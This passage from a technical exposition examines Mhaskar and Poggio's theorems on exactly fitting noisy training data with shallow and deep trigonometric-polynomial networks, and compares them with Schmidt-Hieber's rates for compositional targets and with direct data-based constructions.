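leaves every polynomial of degree below $n/2$ unchanged, and it enlarges no function by more than a constant factor. Let $Q$ be the best approximation to $f$ of degree below $n/2$. Then $f - \sigma_n(f)$ equals $(f-Q) - \sigma_n(f-Q)$, and both parts are at most a constant times $E$.

The second step builds a tool for local corrections, the kernel

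$$\Phi_n(x) = \sum_k h\!\left(\frac{|k|}{n}\right) e^{ik\cdot x}.$$

The kernel has a peak at $x = 0$ whose height is proportional to $n^d$. At a distance $|x|$ from the peak, its size is at most a constant times $n^d/(n|x|)^S$, where $S$ can be any whole number above $d$ if $h$ is smooth enough. With $S = 4$, this bound falls by a factor of 10,000 when the distance grows tenfold. Replacing $h$ with an abrupt cut-off would give a one-variable kernel that decays only like $1/|x|$. Adding up the contributions of many neighbours would then produce the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$, the source of the logarithm in the classical theory.

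The third step places one such peak on each training input and chooses the heights $a_j$ so that the labels come out right. Let $z_\ell = y_\ell - \sigma_n(f)(x_\ell)$ be what is still missing at the $\ell$-th example, which is at most $\nu$ plus a constant times $E$. The heights have to satisfy the $M$ linear equations

$$\sum_{j=1}^M a_j\,\Phi_n(x_\ell - x_j) = z_\ell , \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,M .$$

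The peak heights needed for an exact fit depend on how far apart the examples are. Suppose two examples have missing amounts 0.1 and $-0.1$, and each peak has height 1 before it is multiplied by a coefficient. If each peak has the value 0.2 at the other example, the coefficients are 0.125 and $-0.125$. If the examples are so close that this value is 0.99, the coefficients are 10 and $-10$.

At most one training input can lie in any small ball of radius below $\eta/2$, so the number of inputs within a distance $r$ of a given one is at most of order $(1 + r/\eta)^d$. Combined with the decay of the kernel, this means that all the other peaks together contribute at most a constant times $(n\eta)^{-S}\,\Phi_n(0)$ at any training input. Choosing $B$ large enough makes this at most half of $\Phi_n(0)$. Now look at the equation for the example with the largest $|a_j|$. Its own peak contributes $|a_j|\Phi_n(0)$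 and the others cancel at most half of that, so

$$\max_j |a_j| \le \frac{2\max_\ell |z_\ell|}{\Phi_n(0)}.$$

The same estimate shows that the equations always have exactly one solution. The polynomial

$$T(x) = \sigma_n(f)(x) + \sum_{j=1}^M a_j\,\Phi_n(x - x_j)$$

then passes through every label. At any other point the sum of all the peaks is at most a constant times $\Phi_n(0)$, so the correction is at most a constant times $\max_\ell|z_\ell|$, which gives the bound $c(\nu + E)$.

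The result is a smooth approximation with a narrow spike at each training input, much like the four-step staircase with spikes. As in that example, the sup-norm error of any exact fit is at least the largest noise, here $\nu$, however many parameters are used. More parameters can make the spikes narrower, since their width is of order $1/n$. In one variable, a degree 100 times higher than necessary confines the spikes to roughly a hundredth of the circle, and the average error falls accordingly. Mhaskar and Poggio's bound does not reflect this improvement because it is on the largest error.

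Because $\nu$ is the largest noise at any single example, it seriously limits the bound's usefulness. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, the largest of 10,000 values is typically about 0.4. A single label that is wrong by 1 makes $\nu$ at least 1. The bound is then useless for a target with values between 0 and 1, even though the localised kernel keeps most of the resulting error near that example.

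### The target $|\cos x|$ and 128 examples

Mhaskar and Poggio illustrate the theory with $|\cos x|$, which has kinks at $\pi/2$ and $3\pi/2$. They use 128 training inputs, either spread over the circle or crowded into one arc, and polynomials of degree 128 and 256. By their formula, the crowded inputs fill the arc from $\pi/4$ to $3\pi/4$, although the text gives $\pi/2$. The polynomials have 255 and 511 coefficients, about two and four times the number of examples. These counts are the same for both arrangements, so they don't distinguish them, but comparing the degree with Erdös's $\pi/\eta$ does.

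| Training inputs | Separation $\eta$ | $\pi/\eta$ | Degree 128 relative to $\pi/\eta$ | Degree 256 relative to $\pi/\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the circle | 0.049 | 64 | 2 | 4 |
| Crowded into a quarter of it | 0.012 | 256 | 0.5 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of the linear system can be calculated exactly for the evenly spread inputs. At degree 128 they lie between 128 and 256, so solving the equations amplifies errors very little. For the crowded inputs at the same degree, even the fastest wave takes about four inputs to complete a cycle. An exact fit still exists because there are more coefficients than examples, but to follow noise that alternates from one input to the next, the polynomial has to combine slow waves that have enormous coefficients and nearly cancel each other. About half of the 128 eigenvalues are close to zero, so tiny errors in the labels can make the polynomial's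 values huge. Degree 256 removes most, but not all, of these small eigenvalues.

The example also makes plain a peculiarity of Theorem 3.1. The Fourier series of the target is

$$|\cos x| = \frac{2}{\pi} + \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\frac{\cos 2x}{3} - \frac{\cos 4x}{15} + \frac{\cos 6x}{35} - \dots\right),$$

and adding up the terms that the filter alters shows that $\sigma_n(f)$ stays within 0.0098 of the target at $n = 128$ and within 0.0049 at $n = 256$. This holds over the whole circle, including $x = 0$, which is 0.79 away from the nearest crowded input. At a sufficiently high degree the theorem guarantees a small error there as well, without a single example nearby.

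No learning method could achieve this from the labels alone. Consider a second target that equals $|\cos x|$ on the arc and 0.707 everywhere else. It is continuous and produces the same 128 labels. At $x = 0$ the two targets are 1 and 0.707, so any polynomial a method returns is off by at least 0.146 for one of them. The polynomial in the theorem avoids this limit because its construction uses the Fourier coefficients of $f$, which depend on the values of $f$ on the whole circle. Mhaskar and Poggio say that the theorem is not constructive and that one cannot build $T$ from the training data alone unless the data are dense on the torus.

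They also consider a polynomial that needs only the labels. It solves the same linear equations with $y_\ell$ on the right-hand side in place of $z_\ell$, so it is made entirely of peaks. The peaks vanish far from the data, so the polynomial is close to 0 at $x = 0$, where the target is 1. They acknowledge that this construction gives no uniform error bound. An earlier result is more useful to someone who has only samples. Chandrasekaran and Mhaskar (2010), in *A construction of linear bounded interpolatory operators on the torus*, obtained an interpolating trigonometric polynomial by solving an optimisation problem. Its degree is of order $M^{1/d}$, and it stays bounded as $M$ grows. It converges to a smooth target at the best possible rate on the set where the samples become dense, and one cannot expect accuracy elsewhere. In their numerical examples it overcame Runge's problem with equally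 spaced points.

Theorem 3.2 extends exact fitting to networks with other activation functions. The construction replaces the kernel $\Phi_n$ with a small network that stays within a fixed distance of it. This changes the entries of the linear system so little that it remains solvable, with heights of the same order as before. The conversion with shifted copies also turns the filtered sum $\sigma_n(f)$ into a network, and the conversion error appears in the bound alongside $\nu$ and $E$. The resulting network fits every label, but its construction still uses the Fourier coefficients of the target.

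### Choosing among the exact fits

Even where the data are dense, bad exact fits can exist alongside good ones. With 128 evenly spaced inputs, $\sin(64x)$ is zero at every input, so adding $10\sin(64x)$ to any exact fit gives another exact fit of the same degree, with an error of about 10 between the examples. At degree 128 the exact fits form a family with 127 free parameters, and all of them have zero training error.

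Theorem 3.3 therefore gives up exact fitting and penalises steep polynomials. For a function $T$, let $\|T\|$ be the sum over the $d$ coordinates of its largest absolute partial derivative, and let

$$R_n(T) = \max_j |y_j - T(x_j)| + \frac{1}{n}\|T\| .$$

Adding $10\sin(64x)$ leaves the first term unchanged, but it adds slopes of up to 640, which cost about 5 in the second term at $n = 128$. Let $T^*$ be the polynomial of degree below $n$ with the smallest $R_n$. Under the same condition $n \ge B/\eta$, the theorem guarantees

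$$R_n(T^*) \le c\left(\nu + \frac{\|f\|}{n}\right),$$

so the training error is small though not zero. At a point $x$ whose nearest training input lies at distance $\delta$, it also guarantees

$$|f(x) - T^*(x)| \le c\,(1 + n\delta)\left(\nu + \frac{\|f\|}{n}\right).$$

The proof uses the polynomial $T$ from Theorem 3.1 only for comparison. $T$ has zero training error, and a classical inequality limits the slopes of a polynomial that is close to a smooth function, so $R_n(T)$ is small. The minimiser $T^*$ satisfies $R_n(T^*) \le R_n(T)$ and can be found from the labels alone. The pointwise bound then follows in three steps. Going from $x$ to the nearest training input $x_\ell$ changes $f$ by at most $\delta\|f\|$. At $x_\ell$, $f$ and $T^*$ differ by at most the noise plus the training error. Going back to $x$ changes $T^*$ by at most $\delta\|T^*\|$, and $\|T^*\|$ is at most $n R_n(T^*)$.

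This theorem describes something a learner could achieve. Suppose $\nu = 0.01$, the target's slope is at most 1, the inputs are the 128 crowded ones, and $n = 256$. Without the constant $c$, the bound is about 0.035 halfway between two neighbouring inputs. At $x = 0$ it is 2.8, which is too large to be useful for a target between 0 and 1, as we should expect.

The bound also settles what over-parametrisation does to noise. Multiplied out, the expression without $c$ is

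$$\nu + \delta\|f\| + \frac{\|f\|}{n} + n\delta\nu .$$

A larger $n$ shrinks the third term and increases the fourth. No choice of $n$ brings the sum below $(\sqrt{\nu} + \sqrt{\delta\|f\|})^2$, which is always more than $\nu$. In the example, raising $n$ from 256 to 10,000 worsens the bound between two inputs from 0.035 to about 0.62. In the 2018 version, Mhaskar and Poggio remarked after this theorem that "one can reduce the noise with sufficient over-parametrization". They noted that if $\nu \le \eta\|f\|$, one can choose $n$ so that the bound becomes a constant times $\delta\|f\|$, without $\nu$. But that simplification applies only where $\delta$ is at least $1/n$, and there $\delta\|f\|$ is at least on the order of $\nu$. A later version of the remark omits the quoted sentence.

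### How many parameters the condition requires

The degree $n$ must be at least $B/\eta$, and the number of parameters grows like $n^d$. Mhaskar and Poggio point out that $M$ inputs cannot all be farther apart than order $M^{-1/d}$. For "a right configuration" of the inputs, one that comes near this limit, the number of parameters is therefore proportional to the number of examples.

The theorem requires many more parameters for random inputs than for evenly spaced ones. Two random points on the torus lie within $\eta$ of each other in every coordinate with probability $(\eta/\pi)^d$, and there are about $M^2/2$ pairs. For the closest pair, $\eta^{-d}$ is therefore typically of order $M^2$, so the number of parameters the theorem requires grows like the square of the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, that is on the order of $10^8$ parameters instead of $10^4$, ignoring constants. With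 128 random inputs on the circle, the closest pair is typically about 0.0004 apart, and the degree has to be more than a hundred times higher than for evenly spaced inputs.

Fitting noisy labels exactly can require a polynomial of high degree. Bernstein's inequality bounds the slope of a trigonometric polynomial of degree below $n$ by $n$ times its largest absolute value. Suppose two inputs lie 0.001 apart and noise separates their labels by 1. An exact fit needs a slope of at least 1,000 somewhere between them, so if its values are to stay between $-2$ and 2, its degree must be at least 500. Without noise, nearby inputs have nearly equal labels, so fitting them doesn't require such a steep slope, but the theorem's condition is the same either way. If the same input occurs twice with different labels, no function fits both.

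In the 2018 version, Mhaskar and Poggio argued that practical data are high-dimensional and sparse, so $\eta$ is large and a moderate degree is enough. A moderate degree can still mean very many parameters. For images of 784 pixels, there are about 641 million integer vectors with length less than 2. They list reducing this number as an open problem. One could write the polynomial as a combination of shifted kernels and keep only those near the training data, where the large coefficients are. They do not know whether the theory would still hold, and they expect the calculation might be numerically unstable.

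They also do not compute the constants $B$ and $c$, which depend on $d$ and on the filter $h$, and by their convention $c$ may stand for different numbers within one formula. Szabados's evenly spaced method illustrates how such constants can grow with the number of variables. Its amplification factor is $5/3$ in one variable, but $(5/3)^{10}$, about 165, when it is applied to each of ten variables in turn on a full grid. Noise of 0.01 could then move the fitted function by more than 1.

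### Finding the polynomial

Minimising $R_n$ is a convex problem because the coefficients enter $T$ linearly, so any local minimum is global. Mhaskar and Poggio remark that one can replace the largest slopes in the penalty by the largest values on a grid with $3n$ points per coordinate, which changes only the constants. With $n = 256$, the grid has 768 points in one variable and about $7\times 10^{28}$ in ten, so the method is practical only for a few variables.

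The theorems do not cover the training of ordinary networks, whose inner weights change along with the output coefficients. Mhaskar and Poggio warn against putting a neural network with free weights and biases directly into $R_n$ and minimising over all of them. A network that imitates a trigonometric polynomial has whole-number weights, evenly spaced biases and output coefficients tied to one another, and a free optimisation need not preserve this structure. They state that a network trained this way is "not guaranteed to give the right training and testing errors".

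## Mhaskar and Poggio's theorems on exact fitting: deep networks

A trigonometric polynomial of degree $n$ in $d$ variables has about $n^d$ coefficients, so the exact fits in the shallow theorems quickly become too large to use. With eight variables and degree 100, there are about $10^{16}$ coefficients. A binary tree with a two-variable polynomial of the same degree at each of its seven nodes has only about $7 \times 100^2 = 70{,}000$ coefficients. Mhaskar and Poggio therefore extend their theorems to networks of this kind. The extension is complicated because the training data contain no values of the inner constituent functions, and the average squared error does not combine easily from node to node.

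### Why they drop the squared error

Mhaskar and Poggio use the sup norm because the outer functions of a target $f(f_1(x_1), f_2(x_2))$ and of a network $P(P_1(x_1), P_2(x_2))$ receive different inputs. One could still average the squared difference between the two outputs over the distribution of the original inputs, but they object that this average does not take the composition into account. To benefit from the composition, one has to approximate $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f$ separately and combine the three errors. An average error for $f$ requires a distribution over the inputs of $f$, and this distribution is different for the target and the network.

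For example, let $x_1$ be a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, let $f_1(x_1) = x_1$, and let $P_1$ be a staircase with ten steps. The values of $f_1$ fill the interval, while $P_1$ takes only ten values. An average over the interval gives those ten values no weight, although they are the only values $P$ receives from $P_1$. An average over the ten values leaves out the rest of the interval, and it changes whenever training adjusts $P_1$. In their 2019 paper, Mhaskar and Poggio conclude that there is no natural distribution for such an average, so the theory of deep networks has to use the sup norm and develop "an entirely new paradigm" in place of the bias-variance split.

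This conclusion is too strong. Write $a$ for the true inner values and $b$ for the network's inner values. Good propagation of error compares $f(a)$ with $f(b)$ and then $f(b)$ with $P(b)$, but one can also go through $P(a)$:

$$|f(a) - P(b)| \le |f(a) - P(a)| + |P(a) - P(b)|.$$

The first term on the right involves only the true inner values, whose distribution is fixed but unknown. The second term is at most the Lipschitz constant of $P$ times the inner error. Average errors therefore combine from node to node if the functions inside the network are not steep. But a network that fits noisy labels exactly is often steep, so the sup norm remains a sensible choice for these theorems.

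### The training data at an inner node

Theorem 3.1 requires a degree of at least $B/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the smallest distance between two distinct training inputs. In a deep network, each node has its own inputs and so its own value of $\eta$. For the target $h(f_1(x_1,x_2), f_2(x_3,x_4))$, each training input gives the node for $f_1$ the pair $(x_1,x_2)$ and the output node the pair $(f_1(x_1,x_2), f_2(x_3,x_4))$. Mhaskar and Poggio call the set of points that a node receives over all $M$ examples the training data "seen" by the node. They compute these points with the true constituent functions, not the network's approximations.

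The separation $\eta_v$ of a node $v$ is the smallest distance between two distinct points in its set. Mhaskar and Poggio rescale the output of every constituent function to lie between $-1$ and 1 and treat it as the cosine of an angle, so that each node again has inputs on a torus. They enter a variable twice if two nodes share it, as in $f(f_1(x_1,x_2), f_2(x_2,x_3))$, and treat the target as a function of four variables on the set where two of them are equal.

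### Theorem 4.1 and its induction

Suppose that every constituent function $f_v$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, and that the degree $n_v$ at each node is at least $C/\eta_v$, where $C$ depends only on the graph. Let $E_v$ be the smallest sup-norm distance between $f_v$ and any trigonometric polynomial of degree below $n_v/2$. Theorem 4.1 then asserts that there are polynomials $T_v$, one for each node, whose composition $T$ passes through every label and satisfies

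$$\max_x |f(x) - T(x)| \le c\,\Big(\nu + \sum_v E_v\Big),$$

where $\nu$ is the largest noise in any label and $c$ depends on the graph and on $L$.

The proof is by induction on the levels of the graph. At a node that receives only original inputs, Theorem 3.1, applied without noise, gives a polynomial that equals $f_v$ at every point in the node's training data and stays within a constant times $E_v$ of it elsewhere. On a training input, a node one level higher therefore receives the true inner values, which form a point in its own training data. Applying Theorem 3.1 without noise again gives a polynomial that returns the correct value there. By induction, the values that reach the output node are exact on every training input.

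Only the output node fits noisy labels. Its polynomial passes through the labels $y_j$, which adds an error of order $\nu + E_v$, and no later node can magnify this error. On inputs outside the training data, the inner polynomials have small errors, and good propagation of error bounds their combined effect on the output. If $L = 1$ and distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the coordinates, the error of the eight-variable tree is at most the sum of the sup-norm errors at its seven nodes.

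The construction uses each constituent function's Fourier coefficients and its values at the training data, neither of which a learner has. Mhaskar and Poggio acknowledge that the data give only the relation between the original inputs and the final output. They suggest that this might not be a problem where knowledge of the field determines the network's design, and cite work on magnetic resonance imaging and blood glucose prediction. In other cases, the theorem shows that a good exact fit exists but not how to find it.

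### Inner values that merge and inner values that crowd

Mhaskar and Poggio attribute the advantage of deep networks to two effects of composition. It replaces one problem in many variables with a sequence of problems in few variables. It might also make the training data sparser from level to level, because the separation is measured only between distinct points, and different inputs can produce the same inner value.

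For example, let each of four variables take the ten values $0, 0.1, \ldots, 0.9$, and let the training inputs be all 10,000 combinations, which have separation 0.1. A shallow exact fit then needs a degree of order 10 and about $10^4$ coefficients, ignoring constants. The table compares two choices of inner functions on these inputs.

| Inner functions | Distinct points at the output node | Separation there | Coefficients in the whole tree |
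|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_1,x_2)$ and $\max(x_3,x_4)$ | 100 | 0.1 | 300 |
| $x_1 + x_2/100$ and $x_3 + x_4/100$ | 10,000 | 0.001 | about 1,000,000 |

With the maxima, inner values coincide, and the tree needs about a thirtieth as many coefficients as the shallow network. With the sums, which depend only weakly on $x_2$ and $x_4$, the inner values lie close together. The output node then needs a degree of order 1,000, and the tree needs a hundred times as many coefficients as the shallow network.

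Merging also conflicts with exact fitting. The larger of two variables is 0.9 for 19 of the 100 pairs, so $19 \times 19 = 361$ training inputs arrive at the output node as the same point $(0.9, 0.9)$. If noise gives them different labels, no polynomial at that node can fit them all. Theorem 4.1 therefore needs the unstated assumption that examples with the same inner values have the same label. This always holds without noise. If the noise differs from example to example, the output node must receive a separate point for each example, and then it also needs at least on the order of $M$ coefficients.

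Random inputs rarely coincide when we keep only two of their variables, but they do get closer together. Among 10,000 random inputs in eight variables, the closest two typically differ by about a tenth of the side of the domain. In two variables, the closest two typically differ by only about 0.0001 of the side. A shallow fit therefore needs a degree of order 10 in eight variables, while a node of the binary tree needs a degree of order 10,000 in two. The shallow fit and each of the tree's seven nodes need about $10^8$ coefficients.

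In return, the tree is more accurate. For functions with one derivative, the approximation error falls like $1/n$, so it is of order 0.1 for the shallow polynomial and 0.0001 for each node. By these theorems, working in few variables gives a much better approximation with a similar number of coefficients. They do not show that a deep network can fit arbitrary data with fewer coefficients.

### Theorem 4.2 and its pointwise bound

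Theorem 4.2 gives up exact fitting and penalises steepness, as Theorem 3.3 did for shallow networks. With the same measure of steepness, $\|T_v\|$, applied to the polynomial at each node $v$, let

$$R(T) = \max_j |y_j - T(x_j)| + \sum_v \frac{1}{n_v}\|T_v\| .$$

Let $T^*$ be the composition of polynomials with the smallest value of $R$ on the given graph. If every $\|f_v\|$ is at most $L$ and the degrees satisfy the condition of Theorem 4.1, then

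$$R(T^*) \le c\,\Big(\nu + \sum_v \frac{\|f_v\|}{n_v}\Big),$$

so the training error is small. At any point $x$, the theorem also states that

$$|f(x) - T^*(x)| \le c\,\Big(\nu + \sum_v \frac{\|f_v\|}{n_v}\Big) + c\,(1+n\nu)^H\,\delta ,$$

where $n$ is the largest degree, $H$ is the number of levels, and $\delta$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, measured in all $d$ variables.

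The proof follows that of Theorem 3.3, with the network from Theorem 4.1 as the comparison. But by the chain rule, the slope of a composition involves a product of slopes, one for each level. If every node has the same degree $n$, the penalty keeps each factor below a constant times $1 + n\nu$, which gives the power $H$. If the degrees differ widely, the bound also depends on the ratio between them.

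The exponent in the paper is too small by one. Mhaskar and Poggio number the levels from 0, starting at the nodes that receive the original inputs, and use the output node's level as the exponent. For a shallow network this would be 0, and the term $n\delta\nu$ of Theorem 3.3 would be missing. The chain rule gives one factor per level of nodes, so the exponent $H$ should be 1 for a shallow network and 3 for the eight-variable tree.

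Noise can make this power very large. With $\nu = 0.01$ and degree 100, the factor in front of $\delta$ is 2 for a shallow network and 8 for the tree. At degree 1,000, it is 11 for the shallow network and 1,331 for the tree. The bound is useful only if $n\nu$ is not much larger than 1. Since $n$ must be at least $C/\eta_v$ at every node, the noise can be at most about the smallest separation among the inner data, which is about 0.0001 for the 10,000 random inputs above.

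Unlike Theorem 4.1, this theorem requires only information that a learner could have in principle, because the minimiser depends only on the graph and the training data. But finding the minimiser is no longer a convex problem. Even for the simplest composition, $a(bx)$ fitted to labels $y = x$, the parameters $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$ both fit perfectly, while their midpoint $a = b = 0$ gives the zero function. Mhaskar and Poggio do not give an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the minimum.

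### The distance to the nearest training input

The graph does not reduce $\delta$. If a million training inputs are spread as evenly as possible over a cube in $d$ dimensions, each accounts for a millionth of the volume. A small cube of that volume has a side $10^{-6/d}$ times the full side, which is 0.18 for $d = 8$ and 0.87 for $d = 100$. Some points are therefore at least half that far from every training input, or 0.09 of the full side for $d = 8$ and 0.44 for $d = 100$.

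Suppose the labels have no noise and the target varies between 0 and 1, with a slope of about 1. Ignoring the constant, the bound for $d = 100$ is at least 0.44 at some points, while always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5 without any data. Halving $\delta$ takes 256 times as many examples for $d = 8$ and about $10^{30}$ times as many for $d = 100$. The graph removes the curse of dimensionality from the parameter count by replacing $n^d$ with a sum of terms $n^k$, but it doesn't remove it from the number of examples.

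A single node takes only two variables, and the same million inputs, spread evenly over two variables, are only 0.001 apart. If the data included the value of every constituent function at every example, one could fit each node separately from this dense set, and good propagation of error would keep the total error small. But the labels record only the final output, so the proof has to compare whole inputs. This is a limit of the proof, and it does not show that every method needs so many examples when the target is compositional.

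The bound improves if the data lie on a low-dimensional set. A million inputs spread over a two-dimensional surface have a spacing of about 0.001 of its width, even if the surface winds through a 100-dimensional space. For test points on the surface, $\delta$ is then tiny, and the theorem still applies because it does not require the inputs to fill the cube. Theorem 3.3 contains the same $\delta$, so shallow networks benefit in the same way. The advantage of depth here is that it reduces the number of coefficients, since a shallow polynomial of degree $n$ still has $n^{100}$.

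Data that lie only near the surface are harder to handle. If every coordinate can deviate by up to 0.05, a test input can be about 0.1 from the nearest training input even if the surface is densely covered, because no realistic number of examples fills the remaining 98 dimensions. Mhaskar (2019), in *A direct approach for function approximation on data defined manifolds*, treats such a deviation as noise, so a point near the surface counts as a point on it with a disturbed label. This would greatly weaken the result of Theorem 4.2. With a slope of 1 and degree 100, a disturbance of 0.05 makes $1 + n\nu$ equal to 6, and its third power is 216.

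### Building the approximation directly from the data

The 2019 manifold paper was also the start of a different programme, in which no minimisation takes place. Its setting is a manifold, here a smooth surface of $q$ dimensions inside the $d$-dimensional space of inputs. Earlier methods first estimated the shape of the manifold from the data and then approximated the target on it, so errors in the estimated shape spoiled the approximation. Mhaskar and O'Dowd (2024), in *Learning on manifolds without manifold learning*, use only its dimension. They project the inputs onto a sphere and define

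$$F(x) = \frac{y_1\,K(x\cdot x_1) + \dots + y_M\,K(x\cdot x_M)}{M},$$

where $K$ is a fixed polynomial of degree below $n$ with a narrow peak at 1, whose form depends on $q$. The product $x \cdot x_j$ is close to 1 only if $x$ is close to $x_j$, so $F(x)$ is essentially a weighted average of the labels of nearby examples. The formula has no coefficients to train, and the user chooses only $n$ and $q$, if necessary by testing several values on examples kept aside.

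If the examples are spread evenly over the manifold and the target has smoothness $m$ below 2, the largest error on the manifold is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log M}{M}\right)^{m/(q+2m)}.$$

The number of inputs $d$ does not appear in the exponent. For a million examples and $m = 1$, the expression is about 0.06 on a two-dimensional manifold and 0.33 on an eight-dimensional one. If the examples are spread unevenly, the formula estimates the target multiplied by the data density, so Mhaskar and colleagues suggest dividing by the same sum with every label set to 1.

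The sup-norm error tends to zero as $M$ grows, because the noise has mean zero and averages out. No exact fit to noisy labels can achieve this. Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 assume only that the noise is at most $\nu$, and their bounds never fall below a multiple of $\nu$.

Mhaskar and colleagues argue against minimising a loss partly because a loss averages over all inputs. For squared error, the best trigonometric polynomial of a given degree is the truncated Fourier series. They compare it with the filtered sum $\sigma_n$ from the proof of Theorem 3.1 on the function $|\cos x|^{1/4}$, which has a sharp cusp at two points. The cusps affect the truncated series everywhere, and at degree 256 its error is at most 0.0001 at only 3.5% of the points, compared with 79% for the filtered sum.

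Mhaskar and O'Dowd make the same point with 8,192 exact samples of a function on the circle. They tuned their formula to nearly match the root-mean-square error of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, an older method that averages labels with positive weights. The formula was more accurate at over 90% of the test points, but its largest error was higher. They conclude that the sup norm, which Mhaskar and Poggio had used to define generalisation error, can also be misleading. Pointwise bounds like those in Theorems 3.3 and 4.2 avoid both problems.

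Another argument is that training targets the wrong function. O'Dowd's thesis *Learning Without Training* (2026), which Mhaskar supervised, distinguishes the model closest to the target from the model with the smallest expected loss and the model with the smallest loss on the training examples. Approximation theorems describe the closest model, while training minimises the loss on the examples, and the resulting models may differ. The warning is fair, but it does not refute loss minimisation. Barron's 1994 bound, for instance, covers the shallow network that best fits the data, and it accounts for both the approximation error and the finite sample.

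Training may not find even the best fit to the examples. O'Dowd cites a ReLU network that was supposed to learn $|t|$, which two units represent exactly, but produced a constant because its initial parameters were poorly chosen. Mhaskar and colleagues add that training tends to learn the slowly varying parts of a target first and has difficulty with the rapidly varying ones. They also distrust using approximation rates to choose a model's size, because an existence proof can guarantee far better accuracy than any known construction from data achieves, as the two rates for shallow ReLU networks with 1,024 inputs showed. If a proof does construct the approximation from the data, they see no need to minimise the loss on the examples.

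They acknowledge that the prevailing approach has been remarkably successful in practice. To support their own, they report that direct constructions outperformed the deep networks typically used to predict blood sugar and to recognise hand gestures from radio signals. Both tasks are specialised, and the error rate above is of little help unless $q$ is small. If a target varies over many dimensions but is compositional, the direct formula cannot use the composition.

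Mhaskar extended the 2019 construction to deep networks through good propagation of error, with a network of Gaussian units at each node, but applying it to data again requires values of the inner functions. In their 2026 review, Mhaskar and colleagues list designing a deep network without training as an open problem. Someone would first have to identify the right features, meaning the quantities that the inner nodes should compute. They do not accept the common answer that deep networks find these features automatically, calling it a "vicious circle" because the only evidence that the networks have found the right features is that they work.

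## How many training examples compositional functions require

Mhaskar and Poggio's guarantee for penalised deep networks requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs $d$, even when the target is a tree of two-input functions. Statisticians have proved that compositional targets need far fewer examples when the error is measured by the excess risk for squared loss, which is an average.

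### The best rate for smooth functions

A model with $N$ parameters can approximate a target with $m$ derivatives to a squared error of about $N^{-2m/d}$. Fitting the parameters to $M$ examples whose noise has variance 1 adds an estimation error of about $N/M$, as in the staircase example. Without constants, the excess risk is

$$N^{-2m/d} + \frac{N}{M}.$$

The two terms are equal when $N = M^{d/(2m+d)}$, and each is then $M^{-2m/(2m+d)}$, the rate that Barron cites. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that this rate is minimax, meaning that no method can guarantee a better one for all such targets (Bauer and Kohler, 2019, *On Deep Learning as a Remedy for the Curse of Dimensionality*).

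With $d = 8$ and $m = 1$ the rate is $M^{-1/5}$, so a squared error of 0.01 takes about $10^{10}$ examples, ignoring constants. A grid with cells of side 0.1 has $10^8$ cells in eight dimensions. Averaging about 100 examples in each cell reduces the noise from standard deviation 1 to 0.1, so the whole grid takes about $10^8 \times 100 = 10^{10}$ examples.

Each node of a binary tree has only two inputs, so the same grid has 100 cells, and 100 examples per cell makes $10^4$ examples. This matches the formula with $d$ replaced by $k = 2$, which gives a rate of $M^{-1/2}$. Halving the squared error then takes four times as many examples instead of 32 times.

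The calculation for the tree assumes we can average labels within the cells of each node, but the labels record only the final output. Showing that the rate still holds without labels for the intermediate nodes requires a theorem.

### Schmidt-Hieber's theorem

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, proved that one can reach the faster rate by fitting the whole network at once. Suppose node $v$ of the target's graph has $k_v$ inputs and its constituent function has smoothness $m_v \ge 1$. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess risk is then at most of order

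$$\max_v\, M^{-\frac{2m_v}{2m_v + k_v}} .$$

The exponent equals $2/(2 + k_v/m_v)$, so the ratio $k_v/m_v$, which Poggio and colleagues call the effective dimension of a node, determines the number of examples as well as the number of units. The node with the largest ratio sets the rate. In the five-variable graph from Mhaskar and colleagues, two nodes have three inputs. If the constituent functions are Lipschitz, the rate is $M^{-2/5}$, so a squared error of 0.01 requires about $10^5$ examples, compared with about $10^7$ for a general Lipschitz function of five variables.

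Constituent functions rougher than Lipschitz slow the rate further, because they magnify errors in their inputs. If the outer function behaves like a square root, the theorem treats every function inside it as half as smooth. Functions with many inputs don't slow the rate if they are smooth enough. In $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, the final sum has $d$ inputs but is infinitely smooth, so the one-variable functions set the rate, which is $M^{-2m/(2m+1)}$. Since a target can be written as a composition in many ways, Schmidt-Hieber advises choosing the one that gives the fastest rate.

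The theorem covers ReLU networks with about $\log M$ layers and weights no larger than 1 in absolute value. Only $s$ of the weights are non-zero, where $s$ is of order $M \log M$ times the rate. For the eight-variable tree with 10,000 examples, $s$ is about 900.

The proof has an approximation part and an estimation part. In the approximation part, Schmidt-Hieber builds a small network for each constituent function and combines their errors in the sup norm, as in good propagation of error. A small sup-norm error implies a small excess risk, so the sup norm is needed only in the proof. A theory of average error for deep networks is therefore possible despite Mhaskar and Poggio's objection to averages.

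The estimation part depends on how many essentially different networks the class contains. If we round every weight to a fine grid, $\mathcal{N}$ candidates remain. Picking the one with the lowest training error adds an excess risk of about $(\log \mathcal{N})/M$, because the probability that a bad candidate has a low error on $M$ training examples shrinks exponentially in $M$. For networks with $s$ non-zero weights, $\log\mathcal{N}$ is proportional to $s$, up to a depth factor and logarithmic factors.

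This count also shows how not knowing the target's graph affects the number of examples needed. There are at most $P^s$ ways to choose which $s$ of $P$ possible weights are non-zero, so the logarithm of the number of choices is at most $s \log P$. Even for a billion possible weights, $\log P$ is only about 21. Not knowing the graph therefore multiplies the number of examples by a modest factor, although trying every graph would take an infeasible amount of computation.

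### Why no method can do better

Schmidt-Hieber also proved a matching lower bound for every estimation method, with or without a network. The bound requires inputs to be spread fairly evenly over the cube, and no node to have more inputs than any earlier stage of the composition has.

The proof of the lower bound adds small bumps to the hardest constituent function, and the other constituents pass its value on to the output. For a Lipschitz function of two variables, the square is divided into 100 cells of side 0.1, and each cell may or may not have a bump. The bump's height is of order 0.1, since a higher one would be too steep for a Lipschitz function. With 10,000 examples, about 100 fall into each cell, and averaging their labels leaves an uncertainty of 0.1, as large as the bump. Any method will therefore get a fixed share of the cells wrong, so its squared error is at least of order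 0.01.

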